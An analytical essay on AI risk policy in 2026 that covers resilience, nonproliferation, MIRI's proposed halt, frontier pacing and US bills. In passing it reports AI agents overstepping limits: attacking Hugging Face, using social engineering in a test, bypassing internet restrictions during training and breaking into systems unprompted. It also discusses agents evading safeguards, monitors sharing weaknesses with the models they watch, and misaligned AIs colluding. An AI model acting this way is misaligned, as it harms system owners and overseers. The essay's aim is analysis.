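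The package also encourages adoption. An American law in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online commerce. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar legal clarity for AI, along with training and open government data. They warn against haste, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Faster adoption would use up some of the time that slow diffusion provides, so it matters what people adopt. A hospital becomes safer if it uses AI to find weaknesses in its own computers, but letting an agent run the pharmacy creates a new way for the hospital to fail.

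All this depends on three assumptions: that risks arise when people deploy AI, that external limits can control an AI system even if nobody solves alignment, and that defenders can use the same tools as attackers.

### Defences against cyber and biological attacks

A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect safeguards inside models to either block too many legitimate requests or miss determined attackers. They put more trust in defences outside the model, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work against fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them.

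*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. Adaptation can take three forms. Avoidance makes harmful use more difficult or costly, defence stops that use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does. The paper defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep finding risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses work.

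The table sorts some of the proposed measures in this way.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials |
| Defence | Using AI to find and repair weaknesses, paying outsiders who report them | Detecting outbreaks early, stockpiling protective equipment |
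| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, practice in restarting the electricity grid | Factories that can quickly produce vaccines and treatments |

Most of these resilience measures would be worth having even if AI stopped improving, because people already attack computers and pandemics occur naturally. They also don't depend on anyone predicting which model will cause trouble.

### The case against nonproliferation

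The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he notes that GDP growth is average, unemployment is under 5% and radiologists' jobs and wages are still growing. He is much more worried about safety. AI systems can develop abilities that their developers didn't expect, and he thinks this makes AI different from earlier general-purpose technologies. This difference could justify extraordinary rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

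Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

1. It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated it.
2. It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as developers whose products criminals misuse.
3. It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration.

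An intervention needn't have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification they demand. Their main example is nonproliferation. For nuclear weapons, it has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent obstacle for AI, since the main techniques are widely known, although advocates of a halt hope that limits on computing power could provide one.

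They estimate that publicly available AI is "at most a few months" behind the best systems. Keeping it further behind would require restrictions on open-weight models and even on paid access to private ones. These restrictions would have to grow as training became cheaper. Thompson hasn't said exactly which restrictions he wants, so this is an argument about where his position could lead.

Restriction can also leave people unprepared. If a government relies on keeping a capability secret, a single leak or a cheaper training method could make it available to everyone at once. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the 2025 essay, Narayanan warns that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden. Nonproliferation would also leave more products running on the same few models, which would increase the danger of shared failures.

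Kapoor and Narayanan support their case with two historical examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing bomb-making instructions online. The final law covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

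Kapoor and Narayanan find a closer precedent in cybersecurity. For years, there have been freely available programs that find software flaws much faster than people can. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Attackers could use fuzzers too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used fuzzers to make software safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that 15-year-olds could still bring down leading websites in the early days of the internet, and that government support for security might have reduced the damage.

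This is good evidence that society can cope with powerful tools in public hands. It is weaker evidence that society can cope with agents, because a fuzzer doesn't choose whom to attack or decide what to do with the flaws it finds. It also doesn't fully address Thompson's worry about unexpected abilities. Screening DNA orders does nothing about a danger nobody has thought of yet, though backup power and recovery plans help in many emergencies.

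### The time between invention and wide access

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the best systems of the day and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice break into a power grid. A government can watch the few companies able to build the best systems, because those systems need more and more computing power. But once somebody has built a system with a given ability, copying that ability becomes cheaper every year. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

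Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Governments could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Society can lengthen the buffer by temporarily delaying wide access or by forecasting the capability earlier. So she supports some delay but rejects permanent nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan take a similar position. They think testing before release could give defenders more time if companies and governments do it well.

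Toner doubts that the approach will work if AI advances so fast that society faces several new threats within a few years. She also excludes loss of control over AI systems from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### A hospital that takes two years

An example with invented numbers shows how much a buffer can help. Suppose a developer announces a model that can break into typical hospital computers, and four months later anyone can obtain a similar one. A hospital starts improving its defences on the day of the announcement and takes two years to finish, so it is vulnerable for 20 months, from month 4 to month 24. If its chance of a serious attack is 1% in each of those months, its chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

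| Change | Wide access begins | Hospital finishes | Vulnerable for | Chance of a serious attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 4 | Month 24 | 20 months | 18% |
| Forecasters give six months' warning | Month 4 | Month 18 | 14 months | 13% |
| Wide access comes a year later | Month 16 | Month 24 | 8 months | 8% |
| The upgrade takes one year | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months | 8% |
| Later access and a faster upgrade | Month 16 | Month 12 | None | None from this capability |

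A year's delay through restriction helps as much as shortening the hospital's upgrade by a year. But if restriction can provide only a few months' delay, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, most of the improvement has to come from the hospital upgrading faster.

The hospital could do better by fixing its worst weaknesses first. If four months of work removed three quarters of the risk, the chance of a serious attack during the remaining 20 months would be about 5%. No other single change in the table brings the chance that low, and this one needs no agreement between AI companies.

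But a single upgrade won't be enough. By month 24, publicly available models would match the best models of month 20. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, these models could handle tasks 32 times as long as those of the model the hospital originally prepared for. Where AI improves quickly and institutions change slowly, as in 2026, the hospital needs people who keep updating its defences.

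The buffer does not protect against a developer's own agents acting beyond their instructions, because it measures how long other people must wait for a capability that those agents have from the start. If the developer tests the model for two months before announcing it, the hospital is open to attack by those agents for 26 months, and delaying public access does not shorten that period. The monthly risk from a few developers' tests should be much lower than the risk from every criminal with internet access. It is also easier to reduce at the source, because only a handful of companies have to secure their tests.

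### Harm before deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor place AI's risks at the point of deployment, so they conclude in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities improve. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026 makes an important exception. It explains that slow adoption by organisations protects jobs, but that attackers can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI.

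The Hugging Face incident showed that the same is true of an agent acting beyond its instructions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) discusses three such incidents. In one, a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information) during a cyber test that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted.

An agent still needs somebody to run it, so at least one organisation has to adopt it. An agent that copied itself onto other machines might keep running without any organisation adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor class this possibility as a misalignment risk, for which they again recommend defences outside the model.

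Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain that runs from development through diffusion and use to an initial harm and its wider impact. They note that some cases of lost control need not involve a user. An agent in a laboratory can therefore skip the diffusion step, but the later defences still apply. A patched server is as hard for an agent to enter as for a criminal, and a backup can restore data regardless of who deleted it.

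Deterrence transfers less well to systems that pursue goals. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between making a harmful act difficult and threatening to punish it. Prison may frighten a criminal, but there is no reason to expect it to influence an agent, so the threat has to be aimed at the developer, and that requires other people to find out what happened. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish as much detail as it did about the Hugging Face incident. Incident reporting is already part of the resilience package, but to cover this sort of harm it would have to include internal tests as well as products.

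### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to control a system from outside. An operator can monitor it, give it access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible or install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a safety threshold. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and say defenders have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals.

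Scott Alexander disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027. He borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is usually enough against everyone else, but nothing stops Mossad. Alexander thinks a very capable AI system with hostile goals would be more like Mossad, so it is better to make sure it doesn't become an enemy. Intelligence agencies secure their computers but also worry about whether their own employees are spies.

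Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer Alexander point by point because they felt he had mostly talked past them. In their guide, they rely instead on the argument that external limits would hold even if AI improved its own design, though they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The mixed case, where AI acts as an agent but could remain near human level for years, falls between the worlds they have in mind. Alexander accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, and thinks it might work indefinitely if AI stayed fairly limited and didn't act as an agent. His objection is therefore weaker in the mixed case than in his own scenario, though operators would still have good reason to check whether their agents are trustworthy.

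Safeguards are less reliable against agents that keep trying to get past them. Suppose an agent has to get past five safeguards, each of which independently stops nine attempts in ten. Only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, so one careless action is very unlikely to do harm. But if 1,000 agents make 100 attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If a monitoring system stops them after 1,000 attempts in total, the chance falls to about 1%. Real agents may also learn from their failures, which would make it more important to stop them early.

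People disagree on what the Hugging Face incident shows about such limits. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes one camp that sees an early machine civilisation and another that sees an ordinary security failure. The second reading supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that known methods can control agents. It gives less support to their prediction that companies will use those methods because poorly controlled AI makes bad products. A developer has much less commercial reason to be careful with a research model that nobody will buy.

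Alexander also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor calling catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They use the word to mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but more research could settle the question. They contrast it with nuclear war, which they consider uncertain because the future is unpredictable. Alexander replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions. He reads the label as advice to set the risk aside, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't explicitly recommend this.

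Evidence from 2026 that agents have broken into real systems without instructions to do so makes part of the question less speculative, but no incident has shown that they would cause a catastrophe. This uncertainty fits Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of the kind that research can reduce, so their policy package gives a reason to study it.

### When both sides have the same tools

Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that training models to refuse dangerous tasks could deprive defenders of useful tools, while determined attackers would build their own models. Hugging Face's experience supports this warning, since safeguards on commercial models blocked the company while it was investigating the attack. Platformer reports that frustration over this led to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026. More than 40 companies and other organisations promised to develop and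 share open tools for protecting software and agents.

Attackers and defenders with the same tools aren't always evenly matched. Fuzzers have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders could examine their own systems from the inside. But an AI agent that a company uses for its own work may have the same inside access, so the company could lose this advantage if that agent causes harm.

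Alexander adds that defence fails if both sides' AI systems are misaligned. In AI 2027's worst ending, American and Chinese systems that should be defending their countries make a deal with each other. Agents have not yet done anything close to this. A more immediate problem is that a company might use one copy of a model to do its work and another to watch for misbehaviour. The second copy could miss warning signs because it has the same weaknesses as the first. A monitor from a different developer should help, provided the two models don't share those weaknesses, which is a good reason to keep several suppliers in business.

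Alexander doubts that spreading AI makes society more resilient overall. His example is sanctions on terrorists, which a government could impose more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. But the collapse of one of those banks would do far more damage than the collapse of one cryptocurrency. For AI agents, a government might therefore want few developers at the frontier, where it has to inspect tests, and many suppliers of the ordinary models that hospitals and banks rely on.

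### What people have built so far

Research agencies had begun some of this work before the package appeared. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two American agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, were investing in protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks because they expected AI to get better at finding weaknesses. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had also cited Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence effort, and OpenAI's grants for cybersecurity, both of which they called important but insufficient. The alliance that followed in July began with promises, so it is too early to judge its results.

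Governments have done less. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people on both sides of the debate support all three. Some members of Congress had written a letter asking for better coordination on cyber risks. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended.

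They say resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act, while a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. They think decades of added procedures and veto points have made the American government bad at work that needs this much coordination. They add that restrictions appeal to people because the cost falls on the companies that create the risk.

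One of the best practical objections to Kapoor and Narayanan's package is that a policy asking many weak institutions to improve their abilities may fail even if every measure in it is sensible. They reply that governments need these abilities for every future technology, and that restrictions would become harsher and less effective without them. That is a good reason to start early, but hospitals remain exposed until the work is done. Narayanan was more optimistic in his earlier slides, writing of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". The record by mid-2026 supports the claim that there is work to do better than the claim that we are on track.

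### Failures with no event to recover from

Resilience works best when people can tell that something has gone wrong. Hospital staff notice when their computers stop working, and doctors notice when patients arrive with an unusual disease. Defenders then know what to repair, and the public usually agrees that they should. Misuse and sudden technical failures are mostly like this, and so are break-ins of the sort that agents carried out in 2026.

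An influence-seeking system would be harder to handle because there would be nothing to recover from until it acted. Backups would then reduce the damage, but they wouldn't reveal which other systems had the same problem.

Resilience is least suited to a gradual loss of human influence. Narayanan and Kapoor quote a definition of resilience as the capacity to keep the same functions, structure and identity while experiencing shocks. A society in which AI slowly takes over decisions may never experience a shock, because its companies and elections could keep working while people's role in them shrinks.

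Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that they should have been clearer about resilience to diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. Their proposals to protect the press and labour markets do address some of the institutions involved. Bernardi and colleagues go further, examining the loss of control to AI decision-makers in detail. Governments could forbid automation of the most important decisions until AI had passed trials like those required for new medicines. They could also require human approval of some decisions and protect employees who report problems. If an AI executive did harm, a public agency could remove it from power, much as competition authorities act against companies that hurt consumers.

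The trials and approval rules would apply before people lost influence, so they don't need a visible disaster. An agency would need one to remove an AI executive, because it must first recognise the harm and persuade a court or the public that it is serious. By then, the agency might depend on AI auditors to understand the company's decisions. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI's effects can be harder to trace than those of smoking, and society took decades to act on smoking even after it understood the danger.

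## Halting or pacing frontier development

Hospitals and small government agencies may need years to prepare for capable agents, while developers in 2026 produced new models every few months. Slowing development would narrow that gap. A halt might stop frontier development for decades, while pacing would slow it or pause parts of it as companies kept training better models.

### A draft agreement for a halt

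*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a halt could work. Scher and colleagues belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to a catastrophe. But Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

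The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, because most frontier development takes place there. The coalition would limit the total number of calculations each training run could use.

| Calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is low enough that the agreement would have prohibited both the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

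To enforce the limit, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners use them for. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a secret project would need many more to finish in a reasonable time, and large numbers of chips are easier to find.

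The coalition would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could use other means to disrupt a dangerous project.

People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting it, including a record of alignment researchers solving problems over many years, broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence, and a single cautious AI project that the whole world could monitor. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

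They acknowledge that under such an agreement the world would give up some benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, and governments would gain powers over researchers and data centres that they could abuse. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet, so they propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full halt.

### How better methods erode the limit

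A fixed limit on the computing power used for training weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year.

OpenAI has never said how much computing power GPT-4's training used, but outside estimates put it at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, or 20 times the limit. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the largest legal run becomes equivalent to one of that size after ln 20 / ln g years. That is 2.7 years if efficiency triples annually and 1.7 years if it rises sixfold. The table also shows how long it would take to match two larger runs.

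| Size of run to match | Efficiency rises 3 times a year | Efficiency rises 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ (about GPT-4) | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 10²⁶ | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10²⁷ | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

These figures assume that the larger run uses the best methods available when the limit takes effect. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and after three years of threefold annual gains, training it would take only about 7 × 10²³ calculations. A legal run could therefore probably match the original GPT-4 as soon as the limit took effect. After 2.7 years, it could produce something considerably better.

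The coalition could respond by lowering the limit. But if efficiency kept tripling, the limit would have to fall to 10²² after about four years, and 16 chips can complete a run of that size in a week. Scher and colleagues point out that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor them all, and they wouldn't want governments to try.

The proposed agreement would restrict research as well as computing power, because more efficient methods let smaller training runs match larger ones. If the restrictions cut efficiency gains from 3 times a year to 1.3 times, it would be more than 11 years before a legal run could match one of GPT-4's size. The restrictions would also reduce the chance of a sudden advance. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years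 of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could weaken the agreement with little warning.

Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the research limits because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. Even so, this seems like the weakest part of the agreement, because a few people might be able to develop a better algorithm without the building full of chips that a large training run needs.

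AI systems that could do much of the research themselves would help developers compensate for limits on computing power, and might let them do so with few people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say a halt would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. By November 2026, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An agreement designed for the systems of 2025 would probably need stricter rules if governments adopted it now.

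### From a letter to a plan for pacing

A week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

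The letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). It didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this might be worth doing even for people who don't want a slowdown yet, because companies and governments can't create a way to cooperate in the middle of an emergency. Without preparation, they would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

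Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should begin slowing down because AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

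Amodei proposed three steps, which needn't happen in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

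Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Banks already have a similar arrangement, in which government supervisors sometimes sit alongside staff. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given the evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Outsiders can't verify a slowdown without seeing the work that is supposed to have slowed.

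### What developers actually paused

Both companies paused some of their work in 2026, though each pause covered different activities.

| Began | Developer | Came after | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Break-ins by its models during tests | External cyber tests and some higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks |
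| September | OpenAI | An agent bypassed internet restrictions during training | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the July breach forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI gives the length of that pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause in September. Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

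Anthropic's November delay was different because it was meant to prevent a problem. The company moved pretraining to January and said it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company had also held back the general release of some new models.

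Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and it decides when its safeguards are good enough. But its prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and companies can face legal trouble for false statements there. The post therefore takes the delay to be real but doubts that it cost much, since Anthropic's products kept appearing on schedule.

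In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The later pauses show that a developer may still stop voluntarily, but a pledge gives the public little assurance if the company can withdraw it.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a more specific proposal, that Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

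The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the slowdown Amodei proposes is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing a car from 90 km/h to about 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop.

Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to become dangerous. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. A 90-day rule could still give evaluators time to study each model before it influenced the next one. Two weeks would probably be too short to investigate a subtle fault, though it might be long enough to spot an obvious one.

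Safety research may also be hard to distinguish from capability research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. If Anthropic alone decides which projects count as safety work, it can gradually come to exempt more research than it restricts.

### The bills in December 2026

None of these measures was federal law in early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states making their own rules because there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached a full House vote by mid-September.

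One of the main proposals is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July with several colleagues. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That threshold is 100 times MIRI's limit, and developers that cross it would face these duties rather than a ban.

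The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Covering internal use is important because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for customers.

Anthropic has written a competing draft that makes it harder for the government to intervene. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the government could block a model only if people could foresee it soon killing or badly hurting more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

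The Hugging Face attack did little damage, so officials might have struggled to meet this test in July. They would easily meet it for the more capable group of agents that Amodei fears, but only if somebody recognised the danger beforehand. The draft would require registered outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, which helps only if they can see what is happening inside the company.

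| | Power to stop development | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Countries prohibit all training above the limit | None, since the halt applies before anyone shows harm |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary suspends a developer's work | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge blocks a model at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of harm above set levels, from one of three causes |

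The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement and let states keep stricter laws. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, so the bill could lose its main Republican supporter. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further by pausing advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain with Donald Trump still president.

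### No obvious place to stop

Gradual progress makes it hard to choose when to halt. Each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, which usually did no great harm, so someone can always argue for training one more. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and conclude that governments should halt development well before one might appear.

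But gradual progress also produces evidence. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI development made little sense at the time, because the models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people effectively. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 make mistakes that researchers can learn from. The Hugging Face incident also changed Altman's mind about pacing, which abstract arguments apparently hadn't done.

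The evidence for a halt becomes more persuasive over time, but a halt also becomes harder to enforce, so better evidence doesn't solve the problem of timing. Once companies have trained dangerous models, governments have to control those models as well as limit future training. Chips also spread to more places every year. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about hidden intentions suggests that the most dangerous system might give no warning.

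Governments should probably prepare the means to halt frontier development before deciding whether to halt it. They could start now by registering large collections of chips and testing ways to inspect them. This would cost much less than a halt, and would still be useful for pacing development if a halt turned out to be unnecessary.

### When a pause ends

A pause could make progress less gradual. If factories keep making AI chips while developers can't use them for large training runs, the unused computing power builds up into a "hardware overhang". When the pause ends, developers can train much larger models immediately.

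Suppose the stock of chips doubles and training efficiency triples every year. Developers can then use six times as much effective computing power each year as the year before. If they stop training for three years, they can use 6³, or 216, times as much as soon as they start again. That is no more than they would have had without the pause, but they reach it in one step instead of three, so society loses the chance to learn from the models in between.

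The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. If research limits reduced efficiency gains to 1.3 times a year, effective computing power would still grow about 18 times in three years. If the world also stopped adding chips, it would grow only 2.2 times. Governments could then raise the limit a little each year instead of removing it all at once. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would create very little overhang, about 23% more effective computing power at the original rates.

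MIRI's agreement tracks new chips without banning their production, so it could create a considerable overhang. Scher and colleagues recognise the related danger that a country might leave the agreement and use its chips to build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could make that take a decade or more. They rejected that option because they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI and thought a less drastic plan would be easier to agree on.

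A planned end to the halt should be fairly safe, since governments would have waited for alignment researchers to succeed. It would be more dangerous if the agreement collapsed before the researchers succeeded, because several countries might then race to use large stocks of chips, with less trust between them than before.

### What people would do with the time

Delay helps only if somebody uses it to reduce the danger. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Altman gave a different reason for delay on the podcast "Invest Like the Best", where he said society may need time "to harden around some of these new capability levels" (quoted in Axios).

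Short pauses serve Amodei's purpose much better than Altman's. A developer's engineers can find faults in a training process within weeks, but a hospital that needs two years to upgrade its defences hardly benefits from a few weeks' delay. In the earlier hospital example, delaying wide access to a dangerous model by six weeks would cut the chance of a serious attack from about 18% to 17%. A delay has to last a year or more to make much difference to institutions that change slowly.

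A halt would give researchers enough time, but they might find some of it hard to use. Scher and colleagues expect the most difficult alignment problems to appear only in systems more advanced than today's, and developers couldn't build those during a halt. Researchers could still study existing models and develop better theories and tools. But eventually they might be unable to tell whether their methods would work on the next generation without training it.

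Pacing avoids this difficulty because new models keep arriving, though each one brings its own risks. The best policy might therefore be to slow down a lot between generations and require specific results before continuing. For example, a developer might have to explain why its last model misbehaved and show that the fix works in new situations. That would be more useful than a waiting period that ends on a fixed date regardless of what researchers have found. The blogger thezvi worries that companies could game reports on their own safety, so outside evaluators would need to judge the results.

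### Rivals that keep going

AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by continuing, whether or not the others slow down. Embedded evaluators would help by letting each company confirm that its rivals were keeping their promises. But companies would still be tempted to break their own, which is why Amodei also wants a law.

Countries have a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. In reply, thezvi asked him whether he would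 support a pause that included every relevant country.

The political signs for a slowdown weren't encouraging in autumn 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Its suspicion isn't surprising, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. These restrictions could give American companies more room to slow down, but they also make it harder to persuade China to cooperate. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

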